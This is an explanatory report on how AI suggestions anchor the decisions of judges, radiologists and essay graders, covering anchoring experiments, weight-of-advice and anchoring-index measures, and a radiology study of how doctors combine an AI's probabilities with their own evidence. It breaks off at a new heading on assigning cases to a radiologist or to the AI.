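# How AI Suggestions Anchor the Decisions of Judges, Clinicians and Graders

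## What an AI suggestion is, and what anchoring means

Courts, hospitals and schools use software that shows a judge, doctor or teacher a number, a category or a proposed action but leaves the decision to that person. In this report, a "suggestion" is any such output that appears before the final decision. People who see a number before making a judgment tend to give an answer closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers that did not come from computers.

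### Three screens

A judge at a bail hearing sees a risk score of 5 out of 6 and must decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The score's developers studied the records of earlier defendants, found which features were associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and built a scale from those patterns. A 5 means that people with similar records missed court or were arrested again more often than people with a 2. It does not mean that this defendant will flee, and the judge must still decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

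A radiologist reads a mammogram, and software displays a suggested category, "4", beside the image. Radiologists commonly sort mammograms with a standard scheme called BI-RADS, in which category 2 means a benign finding and category 4 means a suspicious one that normally calls for a biopsy. The software's suggestion is typically based on patterns in earlier images whose diagnoses the developers knew. The radiologist must decide what the image shows and what should happen to the patient next. A biopsy can usually determine whether cancer is present.

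A teacher opens an essay and sees that an AI has proposed a mark of 14 out of 20. The teacher must decide what the essay deserves under the marking scheme, whereas the 14 is usually an estimate of the mark human examiners would have given. No test can confirm an essay's mark the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, so the nearest thing to a true mark is one that several careful markers agree on.

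The judge, clinician and grader can each reject the AI's suggestion, but they have all read it by the time they decide, and experiments on anchoring give some reason to worry that this influences their decisions.

### The wheel and the dice

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Their paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that take little effort and usually work but lead to systematic errors.

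Most people know little about the answer to the United Nations question, and their guesses have no consequences. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, reports four experiments on whether an arbitrary number would also sway trained lawyers when they chose a criminal sentence. In the third, German junior lawyers with some early experience of criminal courts read a file about a shoplifter and the relevant passages of the penal code. Each then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was either three or nine months on probation. The participants wrote the number on their questionnaires, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence as if they were the judge.

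Participants who had thrown a nine gave longer sentences than those who had thrown a three. Yet *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research (Englich, 2006), reports that 79% of the participants called the demand irrelevant to their decision. Englich suspected that some of the other 21% had noticed its influence on them, since they were asked after they had chosen a sentence.

Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, took part in a companion to the dice experiment, though retellings often put judges in the dice experiment itself. They read that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, and their sentences still moved in the same direction. In an earlier study, the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. *Anchoring effect* reports that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than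 judges who considered one of 12 months. Experience did not reduce the effect in these studies. Specialists in criminal law felt more confident in their sentences, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the demand had influenced them.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, point out that dice are odd in a sentencing exercise and may have kept participants from taking it seriously. Their own experiments with American judges used numbers that could plausibly turn up in a case. In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first had to rule on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case for falling below the court's $75,000 minimum. Nearly all of those judges denied the motion, and then awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw it. Because the number was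 more realistic, though, judges might have learned something relevant from it. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the motion could have conveyed the defendant's belief that the case was worth little.

### How large the effect is, and how secure

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, 2,177 of them legal professionals or law students. Most of the anchors were damages claims, prosecutors' demands and legal caps on damages. The usual measure in such work is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual answers. People who saw an anchor differed from people who saw none by a d of 0.58. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, d was 0.91. One would expect a larger figure there, since the two groups move in opposite directions.

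Both numbers are probably too high, because journals prefer striking results and the pooled studies showed statistical signs of that preference. Correcting for unpublished studies lowered the estimates to 0.40 and 0.62, which are still substantial effects. Professionals' answers moved slightly less than lay people's in both kinds of study, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

Bystranowski and colleagues list the dice experiment as having 52 participants and an effect size (d) of 0.80. If the sentences followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen lawyer from the group that threw nine would have given a longer sentence than one from the group that threw three about 71% of the time. With so few participants, though, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

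Anchoring in general has replicated well. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, note that a large replication project in 2014 found effects two to three times the size of the original ones. The narrower claim, that lawyers follow numbers they know to be irrelevant, has weaker support. A 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich compared relevant and irrelevant anchors directly. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite it as showing no anchoring on irrelevant numbers, but the meta-analysis lists the same study with a d of 0.74 between high and low irrelevant anchors, and 1.49 between relevant ones. The groups were small, and the results with irrelevant anchors did not differ reliably from those with no anchor, which may explain the disagreement. On either reading, relevant anchors seem to have had a much larger effect in that study.

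Another objection is that Englich's participants usually had to say whether the anchor was too high or too low before giving their own figure. Judges don't have to do that in court, nor does anyone who is shown a risk score. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite an experiment in which the anchoring effect disappeared when the researcher dropped this question. Across the pooled studies, however, the question made no reliable difference, so seeing a number seems to be enough to produce the effect.

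### Why a number moves a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves toward a more plausible value, and stops too soon, perhaps at the near edge of the range that seems acceptable. This explanation fits absurd anchors better than sensible ones, because someone who finds a demand of nine months reasonable has no reason to adjust. It also implies that people in a hurry stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect of time. They would discard the model in its current form, but they still expect the best future theory to involve some kind of adjustment.

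A second account, selective accessibility, explains anchoring through memory. The person treats the anchor as a hypothesis ("could nine months be right?") and recalls facts that fit it, which then come to mind most easily when deciding. The last experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested for this. After throwing the dice, participants sorted words on a computer screen into incriminating and exculpatory ones, and they recognised the incriminating words faster after a high throw than after a low one. If the account holds for images as well, a radiologist who reads "suspicious" will go on to notice the features that look suspicious. The account is uncertain, however, because Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of its key results.

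The psychologists Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor changes how people use a scale, not what they think of the thing they are judging. In their experiment, as Rachlinski and colleagues describe it, people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower estimates for the weight of a giraffe than people who started with the giraffe. Estimates of the giraffe's height, and of how many grand pianos would balance it, did not change, so the raccoon had affected only how people translated their idea of the giraffe into pounds. On this view, a suggested mark of 14 could change what a 12 seems to mean, and a teacher could give an essay a different mark without changing their opinion of it. Anchors should then have less effect on a scale with fixed ends, but Bystranowski and colleagues found no consistent evidence that they do. They doubt that any single theory covers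 all cases of anchoring.

### When moving toward a suggestion is sensible

The dice experiment is a clean test of anchoring because a die roll carries no information about a shoplifter, so any shift in the sentence toward the number rolled is an error. A risk score or a proposed diagnosis is usually informative, and a professional who ignored it completely would often decide worse.

Suppose a teacher would have given an essay a 10 and the software proposes 14. If the two have been equally accurate in the past and tend to make unrelated mistakes, the best estimate is 12, so a teacher who moves to 12 has done nothing wrong. A teacher who moves to 13.5 has moved too far, and one who stays at 10 has ignored good evidence, an error known as automation neglect. If the 14 had come from rolling a die, the right mark would have been 10. Software that learned from teachers with the same blind spots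 as this one adds less information than equally accurate software that makes unrelated mistakes.

Anchoring, in the strict sense, is the part of the shift that goes beyond what the suggestion's information justifies. That part is hard to isolate outside the laboratory. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a manslaughter case with sentencing demands from both sides. When the prosecution asked for 12 years and 9 months instead of 8 years and 9 months, and the defence, going second, asked for the same term in both versions, the average sentence rose from about 89 months to about 103. As the researchers point out, the rise could be anchoring or a reasonable response to two legal experts who had thought about the case, and their design cannot separate the two. In the pooled studies, irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.52 compared with no anchor, and relevant ones had an effect of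 0.59. If people used only the information in a number, the irrelevant ones would have almost no effect. This is only a rough clue, because the comparison runs across different experiments.

Automation bias is a different error, though it can produce the same behavior as anchoring. It means giving a machine's output too much weight, and it shows most clearly when a professional follows a wrong suggestion. It depends on trust in the source, as when a radiologist defers to software because she believes it detects what people miss. Anchoring does not require that trust, since the lawyers were influenced by dice they had dismissed. Automation bias also does not require a number. A display reading "no fracture" can be enough to make a clinician stop looking. One way to tell the two apart is to show people the same figure and vary whether it is attributed to a machine, a colleague or chance.

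A single case of someone following a wrong suggestion is weak evidence of bias. Software that is right 95 times in 100 deserves considerable trust, and a doctor who trusts it the right amount will still sometimes make a mistake by following it. Showing bias requires comparing many decisions made with suggestions to decisions the same professionals make without them.

### Predictions and recommendations

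How far a professional should move toward a suggestion also depends on what kind it is. A prediction is about what is likely or true, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court. A recommendation is about what to do, such as releasing the defendant without money bail. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and weigh it against the harm of jailing a person who would have come back. Two judges can agree on the 30% and disagree about the release without either being wrong about the facts.

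A recommendation contains a threshold of this kind, which the developers or a public authority chose. A judge who relies too heavily on a prediction ends up with a false belief about the defendant, but one who relies too heavily on a recommendation can also give up a choice that the law assigns to the judge, even when the underlying prediction is excellent. Track records are also less useful for evaluating recommendations. They can show whether released defendants missed court dates as forecast, but whether release was right depends partly on values.

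The classic experiments cover both cases. The wheel biased answers to a question of fact. The dice stood in for a prosecutor's demand, which is a recommendation, and there was no correct sentence against which to check the lawyers' answers. Suggestions on real screens often combine the two. A BI-RADS 4 rating means that cancer is suspected and that a biopsy is normally recommended. A radiologist with a very frail patient may agree with the suspicion but doubt that a biopsy is advisable.

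## How the influence of a suggestion is measured

Before researchers can judge whether a professional moved too far toward a suggestion, they have to measure how far the professional moved. They cannot tell this from the final answer alone, because a teacher who gives an essay 13 after the software proposed 14 may have had 13 in mind from the start.

### Weight of advice

The usual solution is to ask for two answers. In a procedure called the judge-advisor system, a participant makes a first estimate, sees a figure from another person or a machine, and then makes a final estimate. ("Judge" here means anyone who forms a judgment.) The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the suggestion that the participant covers:

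weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (suggestion − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, the software displays 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the software's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. Staying at 40% would give 0, and adopting the 60% would give 1. Some studies of diagnosis convert probabilities to log-odds before measuring the movement, because going from 1% to 2% is a bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 51%.

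People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the one they are given. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.48 when the description of the advisor suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice.

People tend to give more weight to suggestions from software than to suggestions from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to guess from a photograph how heavy a stranger was, then showed everyone the same suggested figure. Participants who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants. For forecasts of songs' chart positions, the weights were 0.37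 and 0.21. In a study cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an algorithm's help gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54.

None of these figures shows by itself whether people moved too far or not far enough. When the person and the software make unrelated errors that average out to zero, the best weight depends on the variance (the average squared size) of each one's errors:

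best weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + software's error variance)

If the software and the doctor are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, the value that Bailey and colleagues treat as rational. If the software's errors are typically half as large as the doctor's, their variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 0.8, so a doctor who gives the software a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little. If the software's errors are twice as large as the doctor's, the best weight is 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 is far too high. In the photograph experiment, the suggested figure was 163 pounds and the stranger weighed 164, so even the participants who gave the suggestion a weight of 0.45 would have done better to adopt it outright.

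### The anchoring index

Participants in experiments with wheels and dice don't give a first estimate, so researchers have to compare groups to measure an anchor's influence. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) began with a calibration group, who answered the questions without seeing an anchor. They set a low anchor at the 15th percentile of those answers and a high anchor at the 85th. Other participants answered after considering one of the two. The anchoring index is the difference between the median answers of the high and low groups, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors.

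The index for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. It is also about 0.36 for the German judges who considered demands of 34 or 12 months, but that calculation uses averages instead of medians.

A calibration group also lets researchers calculate the index for each anchor separately. Suppose teachers who see no suggestion give an essay a median mark of 12, those who see a suggested mark of 16 give it 14, and those who see an 8 give it 11. The high anchor moved the median 2 of the 4 marks between 12 and 16, an index of 0.5, and the low anchor moved it 1 of the 4 marks between 12 and 8, an index of 0.25. The index for the pair is the 3-mark gap between the two medians divided by the 8-mark gap between the anchors, or 0.375.

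The anchoring index and the weight of advice look alike, but the same value can mean different things. An index of 0.36 is pure error when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, while a weight of 0.36 is slightly too low when the advice comes from software as accurate as the doctor using it.

### Different weights from the same data

The weight of advice is unstable when the suggestion is close to the first estimate. Someone who goes from 40 to 44 after seeing a 41 has a weight of 4, and if the suggestion equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Researchers commonly exclude cases where the gap is small, and count any value above 1 as 1 and any value below 0 as 0. Logg and colleagues made the second adjustment. This adjustment keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it treats people who moved away from the suggestion the same as people who ignored it.

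Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend regression instead of ratios. The idea is to treat each final estimate F as a weighted average of the first estimate I and the suggestion A:

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

A regression finds the w that fits best across many cases, and it can allow w to differ between people and between tasks.

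The two methods can give conflicting results. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants make forecasts for a fictional city using figures described as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. A regression on the pooled answers gave weights of 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the others. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead averaged each participant's weight of advice, the city's system had the lowest weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The regression weights had wide uncertainty ranges (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's system), so neither ranking is dependable.

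Part of the explanation is that a pooled regression counts each case in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the suggestion. A person might ignore a suggestion 10 points away and go halfway toward one 100 points away. The average weight of advice is then 0.25, but the regression gives almost 0.5, because the wide gap counts a hundred times as much as the narrow one. Such differences are common, since the weight people give a suggestion tends to rise and then fall as it gets further from their first estimate, a pattern that Rebholz (2023) traces to work such as Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt's *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015). Two studies can therefore report different weights just because their suggestions were at different distances.

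An average weight of 0.4 could also mean either that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the suggestion or that four people in ten adopted it and six ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, distinguished these patterns in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The distinction matters in a court or clinic. For example, a doctor who fully adopts one suggestion in four will sometimes adopt a serious error in full, which a doctor who always moves a quarter of the way will not do.

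Another variant, the normalised weight, uses absolute distances to keep every value between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The normalised weight ignores the direction of the movement. If a doctor starts at 40%, sees the software suggest 60% and drops to 34%, the ordinary weight is −0.3, and the negative sign correctly shows a move away from the suggestion. The normalised weight is 6 ÷ (26 + 6), or 0.19, as if the doctor had partly accepted the suggestion. A doctor who overshoots to 80% gets 0.67, the same score as one who stops at about 53%.

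### Why a second reading without AI is needed

Some researchers leave days or weeks between the two estimates so that participants forget their first answers. But experts who see the same case twice often give different answers, so some of the change would have happened without any suggestion. These chance changes don't cancel out, and they make the measured weight of the suggestion too high.

When a first estimate is off by chance, a second estimate and a reasonably accurate suggestion tend to fall on the same side of it. Suppose a teacher who would normally give an essay 12 gives it 10 on a bad afternoon, and the software gives it 13. Two weeks later, the teacher rereads the essay in a better mood and gives it 12. The teacher's mark has moved two-thirds of the way toward the software's mark, even if the teacher never saw it. If the first mark had been unusually generous, the second mark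 and the software's mark would both probably have been lower than the first.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let the true values vary from case to case with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points). The first estimate, the suggestion and the second estimate each equal the truth plus an independent error with a variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15). A regression that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the suggestion then gives the suggestion a weight of

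400 ÷ (400 + 400 + 225) = 400 ÷ 1025, or about 0.39,

although nobody saw it. The suggestion is a clue to the truth, and so it helps to predict any other estimate that tracks the truth. The first estimate is an equally good clue in this model and also gets 0.39. If the researchers require the two weights to add up to 1, as in the weighted-average formula, each gets exactly 0.5. An unseen suggestion would then appear to have received the rational weight for equally accurate advice.

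The false weight is even larger when the software is more accurate. If the software's error variance is 100 and the person's is 400, the regression assigns a weight of 0.67 to a suggestion the person never saw. So if a study of this kind finds that people gave more weight to the better suggestions, that does not prove they used good judgment.

The false weight shrinks if people repeat their own errors. A teacher who dislikes long sentences, for example, will probably mark the same essay down both times. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two readings, the false weight becomes (1 − r) × 400 ÷ 1025. It is about 0.20 at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1, where the second estimate equals the first. The problem is therefore small when participants revise an estimate they made a minute ago, because they still remember it and carry over nearly all of its error, but it can be serious when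 weeks have passed.

Reading a case a second time can move people's estimates toward the AI's suggestion even if they never see it. To correct for this, researchers can have some participants read the cases twice without AI, then calculate the suggestion's weight as if they had seen it. If the weight is 0.20 in that group and 0.44 among people who saw the suggestion, the suggestion's real influence is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.30. This assumes that people average the suggestion with a fresh estimate of their own.

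Rosbach and colleagues had no such group when they asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Their regression gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's figure, and the normalised weight averaged 0.51. If the experts and the AI were equally noisy and all errors were independent, the normalised weight would average 0.5 even if the AI had no influence, because nothing in the data would distinguish the first estimate from the AI's figure. The AI may well have influenced the experts, but these averages do not establish by how much.

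### Counting negative consultations

Many suggestions are verdicts, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", so influence can't be measured as a distance. Researchers can instead count negative consultations, in which a correct first judgment becomes wrong after a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues converted percentages of tumour cells into verdicts with a 25% cut-off and found 38 negative consultations in 560 readings, or about 7%. They cite a review of earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. They also found 29 positive consultations, in which a wrong first judgment became correct after a correct suggestion. A study that reports only negative consultations leaves out these corrections.

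The rate of negative consultations depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the software errs in 100. The doctor's first judgment is correct in 80 of those 100, but the doctor switches to the wrong answer in 20 of those 80. Negative consultations therefore occur in 2% of all cases and in 25% of the cases where they were possible. If the software erred in 500 cases and the doctor behaved the same way, the overall rate would rise to 10%, but the second figure would stay at 25%. The overall rate measures the harm in a particular setting, while the second figure is a better guide to how easily the doctor abandons a correct judgment.

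Chance changes also inflate this measure. A pathologist who hesitates between 24% and 26% may cross the cut-off on a second look, and if the AI was on the wrong side, the change counts as a negative consultation. A shift from 30% to 70% does not count, because it does not cross the cut-off. Repeat readings without AI would show how many of the 38 switches to expect by chance.

### What each design can prove

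The choice of measure matters less than what the researchers compare. Five designs are common, and many studies combine two or more of them.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong suggestions | Whether people end up with the software's wrong answer | How many would have made the same error alone, and whether their trust was reasonable |
| Randomly high or low suggestions | That the displayed number caused the difference between groups | Whether people believed the number or it swayed them regardless |
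| A comparison group with no suggestion | Whether showing suggestions makes decisions better or worse overall | How people respond to right and wrong suggestions separately |
| An AI label against a human label | How much the supposed source matters | Whether either group gave the figure the right weight |
| Readings before and after the suggestion | How far each person's answer changed | How much would have changed on a second look anyway |

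Experiments with wrong suggestions are much more informative when they include a comparison group that sees no suggestions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports such an experiment. The share of correct answers was about 18 percentage points lower among participants with access to AI advice than among those without it, and higher stakes did not reliably change this gap. Participants with access were also less willing to withhold judgment.

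Random assignment to a high or low number avoids the repeat-reading problem, because each person answers only once and chance errors are equally likely in both groups. The result still depends on which answer the researchers record. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' probability judgments, but their treatment choices did not differ between the high and low groups. If the study had recorded only the probabilities, it would have suggested a greater danger to patients.

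Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm or from people helps to separate trust in machines from the effect of the number itself. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.12 to 0.16. Participants still moved 21% to 35% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from people, so the label accounts for only part of the movement. Decision researchers who tried to predict one of the results expected people to prefer human advice. But the preference for algorithms may not extend to professionals. When Rebholz reanalysed an experiment by Logg and colleagues that included national security experts, lay people gave more weight to the algorithm, while the experts gave algorithms and people about the same weight. Comparing labels also requires using the same tasks under each one. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants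 received advice from the three sources in a fixed order and on different tasks, so differences in the weights could come from the tasks.

Before-and-after designs have another weakness. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2026) point out that asking people for a first estimate changes their final answers. The weight given to a suggestion in such an experiment may therefore not apply to a judge or radiologist who sees the suggestion without first giving an estimate.

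The software may also have influenced the first estimate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment in every case learned to imitate its past predictions, even in the estimates they made before seeing the next one. Someone who would once have said 40 might now begin at 55, see a 60 and settle on 57. The weight of advice is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, but that person has moved 17 of the 20 points from their original 40 to the algorithm's 60. Only a comparison with people who have not used the algorithm would reveal the 15-point shift that preceded the first estimate.

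## How doctors weigh an AI's probability against their own evidence

A doctor who reads an X-ray and then sees an AI's probability has two pieces of evidence about one patient, and both may come from the same image. To combine them correctly, the doctor has to judge how reliable the AI is and how much of its evidence they have already used. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this.

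### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a program Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings from the image alone. The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung, caused by fluid or pus, for instance) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

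Radiologists saw each X-ray either by itself or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read images from 60 patients, 15 under each of four conditions. They never saw the same patient twice, so memory of earlier readings could not affect the results. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read images from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read images from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The second and third designs show how one radiologist's reading of the same image changes.

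Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every case with its clinical history. The study counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, and it defined accuracy as agreement with that standard.

The participants had a fair chance to learn what the AI could do. They saw its results on 50 example X-rays, read about its performance and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

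### No average benefit

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's probability scored 0.88, so the radiologists had evidence that the AI did not.

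Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities nevertheless brought no reliable improvement. Without AI or clinical history, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the standard (which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not). AI increased that distance by 0.003, well within chance, while clinical history reduced it by about 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities did influence the radiologists, moving their answers about 18% closer to those probabilities. They also took about 4% longer with AI.

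Seeing the AI's probability for a finding made the radiologists more accurate when the probability was below 20% and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale, so the average obscures both effects. Few cases had very high AI probabilities, so the study provides little evidence about their effect. The researchers used the AI's ordinary outputs and did not plant any wrong readings.

AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence because chance differences between readings could produce it. A very low first estimate tends to rise on a second reading, which usually makes it less accurate because most findings were absent. Sorting the cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability stays the same for a given image.

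The results also depend on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the researchers replaced the specialists' verdict with the average reading of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard may favor the participants, who could share habits that the specialists lack. For radiologists without the clinical history, the estimated effect of AI ranges across standards from a 3% smaller distance from the standard to a 9% larger one. None of these estimates is close to the gain one would expect from adding a strong second reader.

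### A model with two weights

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence by the rules of probability. The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. The AI's evidence takes the form of a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more often its output occurs in patients with the finding than in patients without it. A correct reasoner multiplies the odds by that ratio. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and the model attaches a weight to each term:

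log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The weight b applies to the AI's evidence and d to the radiologist's own. A radiologist who weighs both correctly has b = d = 1. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d and automation neglect as b less than d. Because these terms compare the two weights, a radiologist with b = d = 0.5 shows neither, despite giving both sources too little weight.

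Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI's output is four times as common in patients without the finding as in patients with it, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, a probability of 0.5. A radiologist who halves b, the weight on the AI's evidence, multiplies by the square root of the ratio, 1/2, instead. The odds are then 2 and the probability is 0.67, which is lower than the radiologist's original estimate but still too high.

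Independence is a strong assumption when the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. A faint shadow may have influenced both, and it should count only once. Suppose that, given what the radiologist has already seen, the AI's output is only twice as common in patients without the finding. The true ratio is then 1/2, and the correct probability is 0.67. A radiologist who ignores the overlap still uses 1/4 and ends at 0.5, which is too low. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect.

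To estimate the weights, the researchers needed to know how far each AI output should have moved each radiologist. They trained a separate statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. To correct for chance differences between two readings of one image, they predicted each radiologist's own evidence from other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, since colleagues don't share that person's momentary errors.

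In the version of the model that fit best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight (d) of 0.88. This version assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Statistical tests rejected the other two versions, in which radiologists allow for overlap between the two. The AI's weight was well below the radiologist's in all three versions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in another experiment with AI recommendations, where people seemed to give the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it was.

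These figures are an uncertain measure of how much the radiologists neglected the AI. The radiologists gave an average probability of 0.23, although the specialists judged only about 15% of the findings to be present. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match how often findings were actually present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The version that ignores overlap still fit best, though all three fit much worse than before. On these estimates, radiologists underweighted the AI and their own evidence by about the same amount, so automation neglect in the relative sense nearly disappears.

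### How following the AI a little can do harm

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why its probabilities made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a doctor weighs their own evidence correctly and the AI's too weakly, and makes no other error, seeing the AI's probability never leads to a worse decision. The doctor's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. If that partial move changes the decision, the full move would have changed it too.

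The AI can make a doctor's estimate worse when the doctor also ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, and a radiologist puts its probability at 10% because the only suspicious mark is an old, harmless scar. The AI responds to the same scar and displays 50%. If the AI's percentages are accurate on average, moving from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 5.7. But the radiologist has already taken the scar into account, so we assume the AI's figure adds nothing and the right answer is still 10%. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight as independent evidence would go to 39%. One with b = 0.26 (and d = 1, for simplicity) would give it about a quarter of that weight and go to about 15%, which is still worse than the original estimate.

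Overlap between the AI's evidence and the doctor's can reverse what the AI's output means. If a finding is present in 15% of patients, an AI probability of 30% is, on its own, a reason for more suspicion. But if a radiologist sees something worrying and the AI usually displays 60% or more for such images, 30% is mildly reassuring. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the correct adjustment was in the opposite direction from the one the AI's output would suggest on its own. In these readings, AI moved radiologists' assessments 0.042 further from the standard.

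In another 25.1% of readings, the AI's output pointed the right way and its evidence was at least as strong as it seemed on its own, and AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the output pointed the right way but overstated the new evidence, and the distance grew by 0.032. The weighted average of the three effects is about 0.002, which is how a useful AI can produce an average benefit close to zero. The grouping depends partly on each radiologist's unaided reading, so chance differences between readings probably exaggerate the contrast between the groups.

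Another, simpler reason may be that the AI's probabilities were too high. They averaged about 31% in the first design, roughly twice the share of findings that the specialists judged present. Radiologists who took a displayed 40% literally would have been too suspicious that a finding was present. The researchers leave open whether the participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's numbers meant.

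These averages cover people who differed widely. AI improved the average accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work which found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

### Assigning cases to a radiologist or to the AI

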